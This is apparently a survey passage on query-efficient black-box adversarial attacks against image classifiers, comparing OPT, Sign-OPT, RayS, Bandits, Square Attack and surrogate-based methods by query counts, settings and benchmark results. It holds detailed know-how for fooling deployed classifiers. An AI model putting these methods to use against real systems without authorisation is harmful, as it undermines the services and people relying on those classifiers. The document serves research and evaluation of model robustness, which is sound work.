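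HopSkipJump's median l-infinity distance on ResNet-50 was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000, so its median query count at the usual bound of 0.05 is somewhat above 1,000. The Boundary Attack's median is between 5,000 and 20,000, and OPT's is above 20,000. Square Attack's median at the same bound and on the same architecture was 11, although on different images.

The missing scores do not explain this whole gap. Square Attack's striped starting picture often fools VGG-16-BN by itself, and an attacker who sees only labels can send the same picture and see from the returned label that it worked. The attacks above never use it because they start from outside the bound.

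### OPT and Sign-OPT

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a different way to recover a quantity that changes smoothly. The label itself is a step function: it stays the same and then jumps. But the distance at which it jumps usually varies smoothly with the direction in which one leaves the photograph. For a direction θ from the original picture x₀ with the correct label y₀, they define

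**g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the model does not label x₀ + λθ/|θ| as y₀**

Their attack, OPT, looks for the direction θ with the smallest g. The attacker can measure g by moving out along θ and using binary search to find where the label flips. Any optimization method that needs only function values can then minimize g. OPT does not require the model to have a gradient, and Cheng and colleagues also used it on gradient-boosted decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

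To decide how to turn θ, OPT picks a random direction u and measures the slope of g along it:

**slope = [g(θ + εu) − g(θ)] / ε**

Here ε is a small number that sets the size of the turn, not the perturbation bound. Every new value of g takes a binary search of tens of queries, and the searches have to be accurate because the difference between two nearby values is small. According to the later Sign-OPT paper, OPT needed around 20,000 queries for a single image.

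Sign-OPT avoids most of these searches by asking only whether the boundary is nearer or farther in the new direction. It queries one picture, in the direction θ + εu but at the old distance g(θ). If the model misclassifies it, the boundary in the new direction is nearer than g(θ), and the sign of the change is −1. If the model still gives the correct label, the sign is +1. The estimate adds up Q of these answers:

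**ĝ = Σ sign[g(θ + εu_q) − g(θ)] × u_q**

**θ ← θ − η × ĝ**

The attack chooses the step size η by trying several values, then measures g at the new θ with one binary search and starts again.

Each Sign-OPT iteration therefore uses Q queries for the signs, a few for the step size, and one binary search. If, for illustration, Q is 200 and a search takes 20 queries, an iteration uses 220 queries plus those for the step size. Measuring the 200 slopes exactly, starting from a known g(θ), would take 200 searches, or 4,000 queries. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the estimate from 200 signs has a cosine of 0.029 with the gradient of g, compared with 0.036 for 200 exact slopes. Matching the cosine from exact slopes would take about 314 signs, at one query each.

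Cheng and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks, on small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Each comparison used 100 images. The saving is smaller than the ratio of 4,000 to 220, but OPT does not have to measure 200 slopes before each step, and both attacks also use queries to search for a step size.

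Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump are geometrically similar. At the boundary, both try random perturbations and add them up, giving each a plus or minus sign according to the label. They differ mainly in how they use the resulting direction. HopSkipJump moves the image along it and then brings the image back to the boundary, while Sign-OPT turns a ray that always starts from the original image. HopSkipJump also uses more queries to estimate each direction as the run goes on, whereas Sign-OPT uses a fixed number, Q.

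### RayS

Under an l-infinity bound, a decision-based attack can skip the gradient altogether. Chen (2020), in *RayS*, keeps OPT's question, how far away the boundary is in a given direction, but restricts the answer to directions that change every colour value by the same amount, up or down. These point to the corners of the box that SignHunter and Square Attack also search. A direction is then just a list of plus and minus signs, and the attack repeats these steps:

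1. Flip the signs in one block of the list. The blocks begin large and become smaller, as in SignHunter.
2. Query the picture in the new direction at the best distance found so far.
3. If the model labels it correctly, the new direction is no better, so undo the flip. If the model misclassifies it, keep the flip and use binary search to find the new, shorter distance.

A failed flip uses one query, and the attack runs a binary search only when the distance is already certain to fall. The distance is the l-infinity norm of the perturbation, so the attack succeeds at a bound of 0.05 the first time the distance drops to 0.05. Xu and colleagues note that the method works only for untargeted l-infinity attacks.

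RayS can also be used to test defences. Chen ran it against several published defences and compared the results with those of PGD, a standard attack that follows the model's true gradient. On some of them, accuracy was as much as 28% lower under RayS than under PGD. Although RayS uses only labels, it found adversarial examples that PGD missed with full access to the model. Gradient masking can cause this gap, since RayS never uses a gradient.

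### Searching with a thousand numbers

The Bayes attack that Shukla and colleagues propose also works without the decision boundary. From the first query, it searches within the bound for an input that gets a wrong label, as a score-based attack does, so its query count needs no separate curve of distances. The search is difficult because every query before the last returns the same answer, "not fooled".

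The attack uses Bayesian optimization, which suits problems where each trial takes substantial resources and there are few numbers to choose. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the outcomes so far and uses it to predict the outcome of any perturbation and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. The attack tries five random perturbations, then repeatedly queries the perturbation with the highest expected improvement. As long as all outcomes are failures, the predictions differ mostly in their uncertainty, which is low near perturbations that have already failed, so the attack spreads its guesses out.

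This would be hopeless in 150,528 dimensions, because the budget could never cover all the untried space. Shukla and colleagues search over at most 18 by 18 numbers per colour channel, or 972 in total. For l-infinity attacks, these numbers form a small picture that the attack enlarges to full size, so each number sets the change in a block of about 12 by 12 pixels. For l2 attacks, they are the strengths of low-frequency waves. Both choices make neighbouring pixels change together, as Square Attack does.

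The choice of subspace matters as much as its size. With an l2 bound of 20 on ResNet-50 and 1,000 queries, searching among smooth waves fooled about 64% of images, while searching among 972 random patterns fooled 33%. Giving Sign-OPT the same kind of waves raised its success from 43.5% to 56.0%, compared with 66.7% for the best Bayes attack, so the waves account for about half of the difference between the two attacks at this bound. At a bound of 5, they made almost no difference to Sign-OPT (13.7% against 14.0%), and the Bayes attack reached 20.1%. The ablations do not include random guessing among the smooth waves, so it is hard to tell how much the Gaussian process contributes.

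The advantage was larger in the l-infinity tests, where the bound was 0.05 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. Each attack could make at most 1,000 queries, and the averages cover only the images it fooled.

| Target model | OPT: success | Sign-OPT: success | Bayes attack: success | Bayes attack: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 5.7% | 10.3% | 67.5% | 46 |
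| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 2.9% | 7.5% | 44.3% | 72 |
| VGG-16-BN (ImageNet) | 7.5% | 15.9% | 78.5% | 34 |
| Small network (CIFAR-10) | 12.6% | 31.9% | 70.4% | 76 |
| Small network (MNIST) | 2.9% | 7.0% | 90.4% | 28 |

These counts are in the same range as those for the score-based attacks. They support the suspicion that an attacker who sees only the label does not need thousands of queries, at least on the easier images.

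Shukla and colleagues then gave the competing attacks more queries to see how many they would need to match the Bayes attack's success rate. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT needed five times as many queries as the Bayes attack. On MNIST, neither OPT nor Sign-OPT matched it even with 50,000 queries, fifty times the Bayes attack's budget. The multiple depends strongly on the data set, and it comes from a comparison in which the researchers tuned the size of the subspace on separate images but ran the other attacks with their published settings. They also note that existing attacks can come close to the Bayes attack's 1,000-query success rate with budgets of 50,000 to 100,000 queries or more.

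That caveat fits how the attacks work. An attack that gradually shrinks its perturbation is still outside the bound for most of its first thousand queries, so it counts as a failure under a small query budget. With enough queries, it can keep refining the perturbation in all 150,528 dimensions. An attack confined to 972 dimensions cannot reach a perturbation outside them, however many queries it has.

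### What independent comparisons find

Most of these figures come from papers that introduced one of the attacks, and the papers disagree. Cheng and colleagues write that HopSkipJump is slightly faster than Sign-OPT at first, but that Sign-OPT catches up and ends with a slightly better result. In Shukla and colleagues' test, Sign-OPT was already well ahead after 1,000 queries, with 43.5% of ResNet-50 images within an l2 distance of 20, compared with 28.4% for HopSkipJump. Mahmood and Rathbun wrote their survey of 20 black-box attacks partly to establish when success rates from different papers can be compared.

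The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues runs thirteen decision-based attacks in one codebase. For untargeted l-infinity attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, it plots the distance to the original against the number of queries. RayS reaches a low distance early, as does SFA, another random-search attack, which flips the signs of randomly chosen parts of the perturbation. Three later attacks built on HopSkipJump's framework (QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA) also do well, with similar curves. OPT and Sign-OPT do worst, leaving the distance high even after many queries. CISA, which also uses a surrogate model, reduces the distance fastest early on.

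When Zheng and colleagues instead plotted the query counts of individual images, the attacks formed two separate groups, and the random-search attacks needed fewer queries than the gradient-estimation attacks. This matches the score-based results, where SignHunter and Square Attack gained from staying at the corners of the box. It also agrees with Chen and colleagues' l-infinity figures for OPT, whose median distance on ResNet-50 fell only from 0.287 after 1,000 queries to 0.248 after 20,000.

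The result may not hold for l2 attacks. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both norms, including some designed for only one. Their plot also measures distance by mean squared error, which is the squared l2 distance divided by the number of colour values, even though the attacks had an l-infinity goal. Two perturbations with the same largest change can have very different mean squared errors, so the attacks may rank differently in the plot than they would by query count at an l-infinity threshold of 0.05.

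### Where newer attacks save queries

A few steps in HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT use many of the queries, and later attacks mostly try to reduce the number used by one of these steps. *ADBA* (2024) targets the binary search. It compares two directions by finding a distance at which the model misclassifies the picture in one direction but not the other. The boundary must then be nearer in the first direction, so the attack doesn't need to locate it exactly in either. In experiments on six image classifiers, this raised the success rate under a limited number of queries.

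SurFree (2020) tries directions chosen by a geometric rule, without estimating the gradient. Mahmood and Rathbun report that it produces adversarial examples in 500 queries or fewer. Other attacks still estimate the gradient but also use a surrogate model as a guide. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) reports about five times the success rate of competing methods, with budgets as small as 100 and 250 queries.

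Xu and colleagues reduce the number of iterations instead. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps Sign-OPT's way of finding a direction but adds momentum, a running record m of earlier movements. Before each estimate it looks ahead to the point

**θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm**

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how far to trust the record. It estimates the gradient at θ̃ and uses the result to update both θ and m. Under standard assumptions, they prove that the remaining gap to the best direction shrinks at a rate of 1/T² after T iterations. Those are iterations, not queries, and ARS-OPT also measures the slope along its combined direction, which takes additional binary searches. Nor does a real decision boundary have to satisfy the assumptions. In their experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, however, ARS-OPT and a variant with surrogate models used queries more efficiently than 13 earlier attacks, several of which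 had themselves claimed the lead a few years before.

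## How far do prior knowledge and substitute models lower the count?

The momentum in ARS-OPT helps because a direction that was useful at one step is usually still useful at the next. This is an assumption about the target model, and without an assumption of this kind, an attack cannot estimate gradients much better than NES does. *Prior Convictions* proves that the NES estimate is nearly the same as a least-squares estimate, which is statistically optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. To get a larger cosine from the same number of queries, the attacker needs prior knowledge, either from a general assumption about images and gradients or from a surrogate model.

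A general assumption about the gradient helps only if it is true. For example, if a few entries accounted for most of the gradient's length, known signal-processing methods could recover it from few measurements. *Prior Convictions* checked 5,000 gradients of Inception v3 for such a concentration, both in the raw entries and after two standard changes of representation, and did not find it. The paper found much better support for two other assumptions and built the Bandits attack on them.

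### What Bandits assumes

The first assumption is that the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. The second is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradient values. To test this, the paper replaced the values in each square tile of a gradient with their average and compared the result with the original. Over 5,000 pictures, the cosine similarity between the two stayed fairly high even for large tiles. This is direct evidence that neighbouring gradient entries agree, which Square Attack's ablation had left open as a possible reason that squares work.

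NES uses the slow change only a little, through its momentum. Bandits keeps a running estimate of the gradient, v, for the whole attack and corrects it with every pair of queries. In the l2 version, each step draws a random pattern u and then updates the estimate and the picture x:

**v ← v + η × [L(x + τ(v + δu)) − L(x + τ(v − δu))] / (τδ) × u**

**x ← x + h × v / |v|**

The bracket measures the slope of the loss along u, as in NES, and τ and δ are small so that each probe changes the picture only slightly. η sets how strongly one measurement changes the estimate, and h sets how far the picture moves in each step. Bandits therefore moves the picture after every two queries. In the same paper's tests, NES used 10 queries per step under l2 and 100 under l-infinity.

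Old measurements are useful only while the gradients stay similar. If the cosine similarity fell by a factor of 0.9 with every step, the gradient of ten steps ago would have a cosine of only 0.35 with the current one. A running total that discounted old measurements at the same rate would then be about as useful at each step as five fresh measurements, while requiring only one. The similarity probably lasts longer than that, because the paper still finds it between gradients at points 4.0 apart, which is close to a typical l2 bound for the whole attack. The l2 version of Bandits doesn't discount old measurements at all.

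Bandits uses the similarity between neighbouring pixels by giving v and u one value per colour channel for each 6-by-6-pixel tile, then enlarging both to full size before each query.

The paper's ablation adds the two assumptions one after the other. It runs untargeted attacks against Inception v3 on 10,000 pictures, with a budget of 10,000 queries. The "shared" columns give averages over only the pictures on which NES fooled the classifier.

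| Attack | l-infinity: average queries | Failure rate | Shared average | l2: average queries | Failure rate | Shared average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, running estimate only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandits, running estimate and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 |

On the pictures where NES succeeded, the running estimate saves 30% of the queries under l-infinity. The plain average still rises from 1,735 to 1,781 queries, because the running estimate also halves the failure rate and the extra pictures it succeeds on are hard ones. Adding the tiles saves another 42% under l-infinity and 59% under l2. The ablation has no run with tiles but without the running estimate, so it doesn't show how much the tiles would save by themselves. Going from NES to Bandits also changes how often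 the picture moves, which makes it harder to attribute the 30% saving solely to the assumption behind the running estimate.

### Fewer directions to search

The effect of the tiles on the cosine is easy to work out. Inception v3 takes pictures with 268,203 colour values. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels leave a grid of 50 by 50 in three colours, or 7,500 values. Write ρ for the cosine between the true gradient and its tile-averaged version. With m measured slopes, the expected cosine of the estimate is

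**searching pixels: √(m / 268,203)**

**searching tiles: ρ × √(m / 7,500)**

The factor ρ appears because a search over tiles can find only the part of the gradient that is constant within each tile. For 25 pairs of queries, the formulas give a cosine of 0.0097 for pixels and 0.058 × ρ for tiles, about 6ρ times as large. If ρ were 0.5, the cosine for tiles would be 0.029, and a search over pixels would need about 224 pairs to match it.

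Tiles make the estimate worse only if ρ is below one sixth. If neighbouring entries were unrelated, ρ would be one sixth, because averaging 36 unrelated numbers keeps about a thirty-sixth of their squared length, or a sixth of their length. So the attacker loses nothing on average by assuming that neighbours are similar when there is no pattern. Tiles do worse when neighbours tend to have opposite signs, as in a fine checkerboard, because averaging then cancels almost everything.

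However many queries the attack makes, the cosine cannot exceed ρ, and the attack can't find a perturbation with detail finer than its tiles. The limit on the cosine rarely matters for the direction of a step, because at ρ = 0.5 a search over pixels would need about 67,000 slopes for one estimate to reach it. The limit on detail matters on pictures where no coarse perturbation within the bound changes the label.

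The saving in queries over a whole attack is smaller than the saving for a single gradient estimate. When every step has the same length, the loss rises in proportion to the cosine between the estimated and true gradients, so tripling the cosine would cut the number of steps to about a third, not a ninth. In the ablation, adding tiles cut the shared average by a factor of 2.4 under l2 and 1.7 under l-infinity.

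The benefit was less consistent on other models. *Prior Convictions* also ran full Bandits on VGG16 under l2, using the settings it had found for Inception v3. Bandits averaged 594 queries over its successes, compared with 1,244 for NES, but its failure rate was 17.2%, compared with 11.6%. Over the pictures on which NES succeeded, Bandits averaged 1,219 queries, hardly fewer than NES. This average is higher than 594 possibly because the paper counted the full 10,000 queries for pictures on which only NES succeeded. The test doesn't show whether the tiles or the settings are poorly suited to VGG16.

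SimBA-DCT's smooth waves rely on the same assumption about neighbours. If the attack keeps only the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each side of a 224-pixel picture, it chooses from 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 waves instead of 150,528 colour values. After k accepted steps, its cosine is about ρ√(k/2,352), where ρ is now the cosine between the gradient and its smooth part. That is 8ρ times plain SimBA's cosine, so SimBA-DCT has the higher cosine only if ρ is above one eighth.

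This account fits Guo and colleagues' finding that adding or subtracting a random wave lowers the correct label's probability more often than doing the same with a single colour value. If the probability changed linearly, either adding or subtracting would always lower it. Both fail when the probability's curvature along a direction outweighs its slope, so the higher success rate suggests that the slopes along waves are steeper. The ceiling would also explain why only plain SimBA could finish a few of the targeted attacks.

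### Borrowing a surrogate's gradient

Smoothness is a prior about gradients in general, while a surrogate gives the attacker a guess at the target's gradient for a particular image. The attacker can compute the surrogate's exact gradient without querying the target. How useful this guess is depends on α, its cosine similarity to the target's gradient.

PRGF, a score-based attack, uses the guess to tilt its random probes. Let v now be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and r a random direction at right angles to it. Each probe goes along

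**u = √λ × v + √(1 − λ) × r**

λ sets how much the probes depend on the surrogate, from not at all at λ = 0 to entirely at λ = 1. PRGF uses a few queries to estimate α and chooses λ accordingly, so a better surrogate gets more weight.

A short calculation shows how much the two sources of information can give together. One pair of queries along v measures the part of the target's gradient that the surrogate got right. The remaining part has a share 1 − α² of the squared length, and m random slopes capture about m/d of it. The best combined estimate therefore has

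**cosine² ≈ α² + (1 − α²) × m / d**

For a picture with 150,528 colour values, 25 random pairs alone give a cosine of 0.013 with the true gradient. If α is 0.1, the surrogate alone gives 0.1, and adding the random probes raises this to 0.101. Random probes alone would need about 3,000 queries per step to do as well. If α is 0.01, the combination gives 0.016, somewhat better than either alone. If α is zero, only the random probes help. So even a surrogate whose gradient is 84 degrees off can replace thousands of queries, and the random queries then mainly help on pictures where the surrogate is wrong.

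Other attacks use a surrogate for more than a direction. MCG uses one to train a generator, a network that takes a photograph and returns a perturbation for it. The attacker trains the generator over many photographs, then adjusts it to the target using the target's responses to queries. MCG relies on perturbations transferring from one model to another and on attacks on past photographs being informative about new ones. CISA, a decision-based attack, uses a surrogate to find a misclassified picture, then queries the target for labels to shrink the perturbation, varying the noise from pixel to pixel.

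Zheng and colleagues rank attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures. MCG comes first among score-based attacks for both targeted and untargeted goals, with PRGF close behind. CISA comes first among decision-based attacks in all four combinations of goal and norm, with the highest success rate and the lowest average query count. Most score-based attacks published before 2022 improved either the success rate or the query count at the expense of the other. Later score-based attacks with surrogates improved both and kept high success rates at very small perturbation bounds.

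It is less clear how much of CISA's lead comes from its surrogate. Zheng and colleagues credit the surrogate in one place and CISA's adaptive sampling and step sizes in another, but an attack could also adapt those without a surrogate. The benchmark compares whole attacks and does not test CISA without its surrogate.

### What the count leaves out

The query count excludes the surrogate's training data, the computing time to train it and every gradient computed on it. If an attack takes ten gradient steps on each of ten surrogates before each query, it computes 100 gradients for every query counted.

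Sometimes the reported count even leaves out queries to the target. An attacker without a suitable model can label pictures by querying the target and train a substitute on the answers. According to *Prior Convictions*, such attacks tend to need more queries overall than gradient estimation, but become more attractive as the number of pictures grows, because the attacker trains the substitute only once. Suppose training takes 100,000 queries and each attack then takes 5, while an attack without a substitute takes 400. The substitute lowers the total only if the attacker attacks at least 254 pictures. A paper that reported only the 5 queries per attack would give the impression that the substitute saves queries from the first picture.

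In most published comparisons, the surrogates are ready-made classifiers trained on the same images as the target, with the same categories. It is reasonable to assume that an attacker has such a surrogate when the target is a public ImageNet model. An attacker who faces a company's private classifier, with its own categories and data, may have nothing comparable.

### Do the queries still matter?

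*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) examines how much queries add to what surrogates already achieve in ensemble transfer attacks. These attacks compute a perturbation on several surrogates at once, then use the target's answers to refine it. BASES, for example, gives each surrogate a weight and changes the weights after each query. The benchmark covers eight such attacks, whose original versions used between 3 and 20 surrogates.

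Brau and colleagues compared attacks that use refinement with attacks that do not. One baseline, the naive average, gives all surrogates equal weight throughout and queries the target only to check whether the current image fools it. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, *TransferBench* found that refinement brought "little to no benefit". In their poster, Brau and colleagues make the stronger claim that refinement never improved on the naive average.

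If the naive average succeeds on its fourth check, its query count is only 4, but the target's first three answers had no influence on the fourth picture, which someone with no access to the target could have made. The count therefore measures how soon a perturbation that works on the surrogates also works on the target.

This finding and the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, where attacks that combine surrogates and queries performed best, can both hold because the two benchmarks make different comparisons. Zheng and colleagues compared combined attacks with attacks that only query, which roughly measures what a surrogate adds to queries. They tested pure transfer attacks separately, on another set of images, and measured only the success rate. Brau and colleagues compared combined attacks with attacks that only use surrogates, which measures what refinement adds to a surrogate. A good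 surrogate can produce both results, just as adding 25 random pairs to an α of 0.1 changes almost nothing, although adding the surrogate to the pairs changes a great deal.

The benchmarks also test different sets of attacks. Both include BASES and the older Subspace Attack, but MCG and PRGF are not among the eight in *TransferBench*. BASES uses its queries to adjust a handful of weights, so it can only reach perturbations that some weighting of its surrogates would produce. PRGF also tests random directions that don't come from its surrogates, so it can still make progress when all of them are wrong. The finding about refinement therefore may not extend to PRGF with a budget of thousands of queries.

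Brau and colleagues found that success depended mostly on the choice of surrogates. It was high when the surrogates resembled the target's architecture and fell sharply when they came from other families. Zheng and colleagues tested twelve classifiers from four families and also found that perturbations transferred well within each family. Transfer between families was less consistent. ConvNeXt, which uses convolutions, and Swin, which uses attention, shared many of their adversarial examples, so architecture alone is an unreliable guide to a good surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that transfer attacks lack a standard evaluation framework, which can bias the results.

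### Robust targets need robust surrogates

The target's training also matters. In adversarial training, the most common defence, developers train a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on models from RobustBench, a public ranking of such defended classifiers. The attacks were untargeted and used 5,000 ImageNet images with an l-infinity bound of 4/255. Zheng and colleagues had included some adversarially trained targets, but their overall ranking is based on an ordinary ResNet-50.

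The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against an undefended ResNet-50 and against a Swin-L, the highest-ranked single model in the test. GHOST is a pure transfer attack that uses one surrogate.

| Attack | Surrogates | Undefended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | ordinary | 49.36% | 0.53% |
| GHOST | robust | 17.95% | 8.16% |
| BASES | ordinary | 81.08% | 1.26% |
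| BASES | robust | 17.94% | 12.55% |

Robust surrogates made BASES ten times as successful on the Swin-L but cut its success on the undefended model by more than three quarters. For BASES, Djilani and colleagues replaced ten ordinary models with a robust WideResNet-101-2 and a Swin-B, which belongs to the same family as the target and has the same defence. Some of the rise to 12.55% may come from this similarity, and an attacker who didn't know how the target had been defended might not choose such a good match. The GHOST rows are the cleaner comparison, because both surrogates are WideResNet-101-2 models that differ in their training.

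Djilani and colleagues also measured α, averaging the cosine between surrogate and target gradients over 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary surrogates, even across very different architectures and sizes. This fits the success rates, and it means a surrogate that saves thousands of queries against one model can be nearly useless against another.

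Using surrogates can also be worse than using none. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, fooled the Swin-L on 8.65% of the pictures, about seven times as often as BASES with ordinary surrogates. In a separate test on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, apparently with a looser bound, doubling the query budget raised BASES's success rate only from 13.76% to 14.05%. TREMBA gained more from the same doubling, going from 32.67% to 37.79%. It uses its queries to search a compact code for perturbations that it has learned from surrogates, which gives it more to adjust than the few weights that BASES tunes.

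At success rates this low, the average query count provides very little information. On the Swin-L, an average for BASES would cover roughly 63 of the 5,000 pictures with ordinary surrogates and about 630 with robust ones.

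## How much do step sizes, other settings and code change the count?

Whoever runs an attack has many choices to make besides which surrogates to use. Even an attack without surrogates has settings, such as the step size, and has to be implemented in code. Both the settings and the code can change how many queries the same attack needs.

### The length of a step

Take an attack that moves every colour value up or down by a fixed step, as NES does, and uses 50 queries for each step. Suppose it can fool a certain picture only when the perturbation fills the whole bound of 0.05. Then

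**smallest possible query count = 50 × (0.05 / step size)**

Against the same model and picture, the attack needs at least 5 steps (250 queries) with a step size of 0.01, and at least 50 steps (2,500 queries) with a step size of 0.001.

These minimums assume that a colour value moves in the same direction at every step. The signs in an NES estimate are only slightly more accurate than coin flips, so a value often reverses direction. If the signs were pure coin flips, a value would take on average (0.05 / step size)² steps to first reach the edge of the bound. That is 25 steps (1,250 queries) at a step size of 0.01, and 2,500 steps (125,000 queries) at 0.001. Real runs should be shorter, because momentum makes successive steps go in the same direction more often and many pictures change label long before the perturbation fills the bound.

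A step can also be too long. At a step size of 0.1, twice the bound, every colour value moves to the edge of its allowed range in the direction of the newest sign, wherever it was before. Each new estimate therefore overwrites all the earlier ones, so the perturbation never becomes better than a single 50-query estimate can make it.

Short steps add less to the query count when each step takes few queries. Ma, Chen and Yong, in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, list their settings for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity bound of 8/255. NES moves by 0.01 after every 50 samples, so it needs at least 4 steps, or about 200 queries, to reach the bound. Bandits moves by only 1/255 after every two queries, so it can reach the bound in 16 queries.

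### The other settings

Most settings raise the query count if they are wrong in either direction.

| Setting | Attacks | If it is too small | If it is too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a step | NES, Bandits, SimBA | The attack needs many steps | New estimates overwrite old ones, or a few steps use up an l2 bound |
| Size of a probe | NES, Bandits, HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT | Rounding hides the answer, or every probe gets the same label | The probe is too far from the picture to measure the local slope |
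| Queries per estimate | NES, HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT | Each step points almost at random | Few steps fit into the budget |
| Learning rate of the running estimate | Bandits | The estimate lags behind the gradient | One noisy measurement outweighs the earlier ones |
| Tile size | Bandits | The attack has many directions to search | The perturbation is too coarse to change some labels |
| Interval at which the binary search stops | HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT | The search takes more queries | The boundary's position is too uncertain for the probes to be useful |
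| Share of the picture in the first squares | Square Attack | Each query tests only a small change | Most squares undo more than they improve |

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT are missing from the first row because they search for a step length in each iteration.

The right probe size depends on what the target accepts. A service that rounds pictures to 256 levels per colour would erase most of an NES or HopSkipJump probe. NES adds noise with a typical size of 0.001, about a quarter of one level, so rounding would return about 95% of the colour values in the first probe to their originals.

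Starting HopSkipJump with 10 probes per gradient estimate instead of 100 would cut the first iteration from 127 queries to 37, but the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would fall from about 0.021 to 0.007. Starting with 1,000 probes would raise the first iteration to 1,027 queries, so an attack limited to 1,000 queries would stop before taking a step.

SimBA's step size sets query count against failure rate. If the gradient's entries are all the same size and the loss is linear, k accepted steps of length s raise the loss by |g| × s × k/√d. An l2 bound of ε allows (ε/s)² accepted steps, which gives

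**largest rise in the loss within the bound = |g| × ε² / (s√d)**

Halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed for a given rise, but also doubles the largest rise possible within the bound. With a long step, the attack is therefore fast on easy pictures but cannot succeed on hard ones without exceeding the bound.

When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran targeted SimBA-DCT attacks on Inception v3, they searched for a better step size than the usual 0.2 and settled on 0.03. This change raises the number of accepted steps that fit within an l2 bound of 5 from 625 to about 27,800. At 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step, that many steps take roughly 40,000 queries, which is within the budget of 60,000. With this setting, SimBA-DCT averaged 30,576 queries and failed on 25.5% of the pictures.

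### How sensitive is Square Attack?

Square Attack has one free parameter, the fraction of the image that the first squares cover. With a budget of 10,000 queries, a fixed schedule halves this fraction after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tried ten values of the first share on ResNet-50, from 0.0125 to 0.4, which give squares 25 to 142 pixels wide on a 224-by-224-pixel picture. The attack fooled every picture at every value, with an average below 140 queries and a median below 20. The best value, 0.05, gave the average of 73, so a 32-fold range in the setting changed the average less than twofold. The l2 version performed about equally well from 0.05 to 0.4 and slightly worse at 0.0125 and 0.025.

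This was an easy test, however. The median at the best setting was 11 queries, so half of the pictures changed label before the schedule had much effect. In other experiments, the same researchers used a share of 0.01 for targeted l-infinity attacks on Inception v3, 0.3 for most MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, and 0.8 for two adversarially trained MNIST models. On an MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels, a share of 0.8 is a square 25 pixels wide. The sensitivity test on ResNet-50 doesn't show how many queries a share of 0.05 would have needed in these cases.

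Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, varied two other parts of the attack on the same three ImageNet architectures. One was the number of squares in each update. On ResNet-50, the average rose from 78 queries with one square to 84 with two, 102 with four, 139 with eight and 194 with sixteen. Each query tests all the squares in an update together, so the attack must keep or discard the helpful and harmful ones as a group.

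The other was the timing of the halvings. A schedule that shrank the squares much earlier raised the average from 218 to 272 queries on Inception v3 and from 78 to 92 on ResNet-50, but only from 32 to 34 on VGG-16-BN. Wang considers another schedule slightly better than the original, but the case for it is weak. It lowered the average by about 4 queries on ResNet-50 and about 1 on VGG-16-BN, but raised it by 18 on Inception v3.

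### A schedule learned from data

The effects are much larger on harder targets. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) compared three ways of choosing the squares. The original schedule scales the timing of its halvings to the query budget. The version in AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for testing defences, starts with a share of 0.8 and keeps the halving times meant for 10,000 queries, whatever the budget. The third version, Meta Square Attack, was introduced in the paper and uses two small neural networks to choose the size and colour of each square.

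These networks receive the number of queries so far and a running record of how often recent changes helped. Yatsura and colleagues trained them on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to which they had full access. Training used 1,000-query attacks on 1,000 pictures, repeated ten times, for a total of about 10 million evaluations. They then used the networks unchanged against other models, including some for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

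Robust accuracy is the share of all test pictures that the model still labels correctly after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The table shows it for two models trained to resist attacks, with l-infinity bounds of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Target model | Choice of squares | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Original | 69.7% | 63.5% | 55.1% | 50.8% |
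| CIFAR-10 classifier | AutoAttack | 69.5% | 63.9% | 57.4% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Learned | 63.9% | 59.1% | 53.0% | 49.8% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | Original | 59.8% | 57.2% | 52.9% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | 54.6% | 52.8% | 50.3% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | Learned | 52.5% | 50.8% | 48.0% | 45.8% |

On the ImageNet model, the learned version does as much damage with 500 queries as the original does with 2,500. On the CIFAR-10 model, it does nearly as much with 500 as the original does with 1,000. In each comparison, the two versions have the same target, bound and starting stripes, and differ only in their choice of squares.

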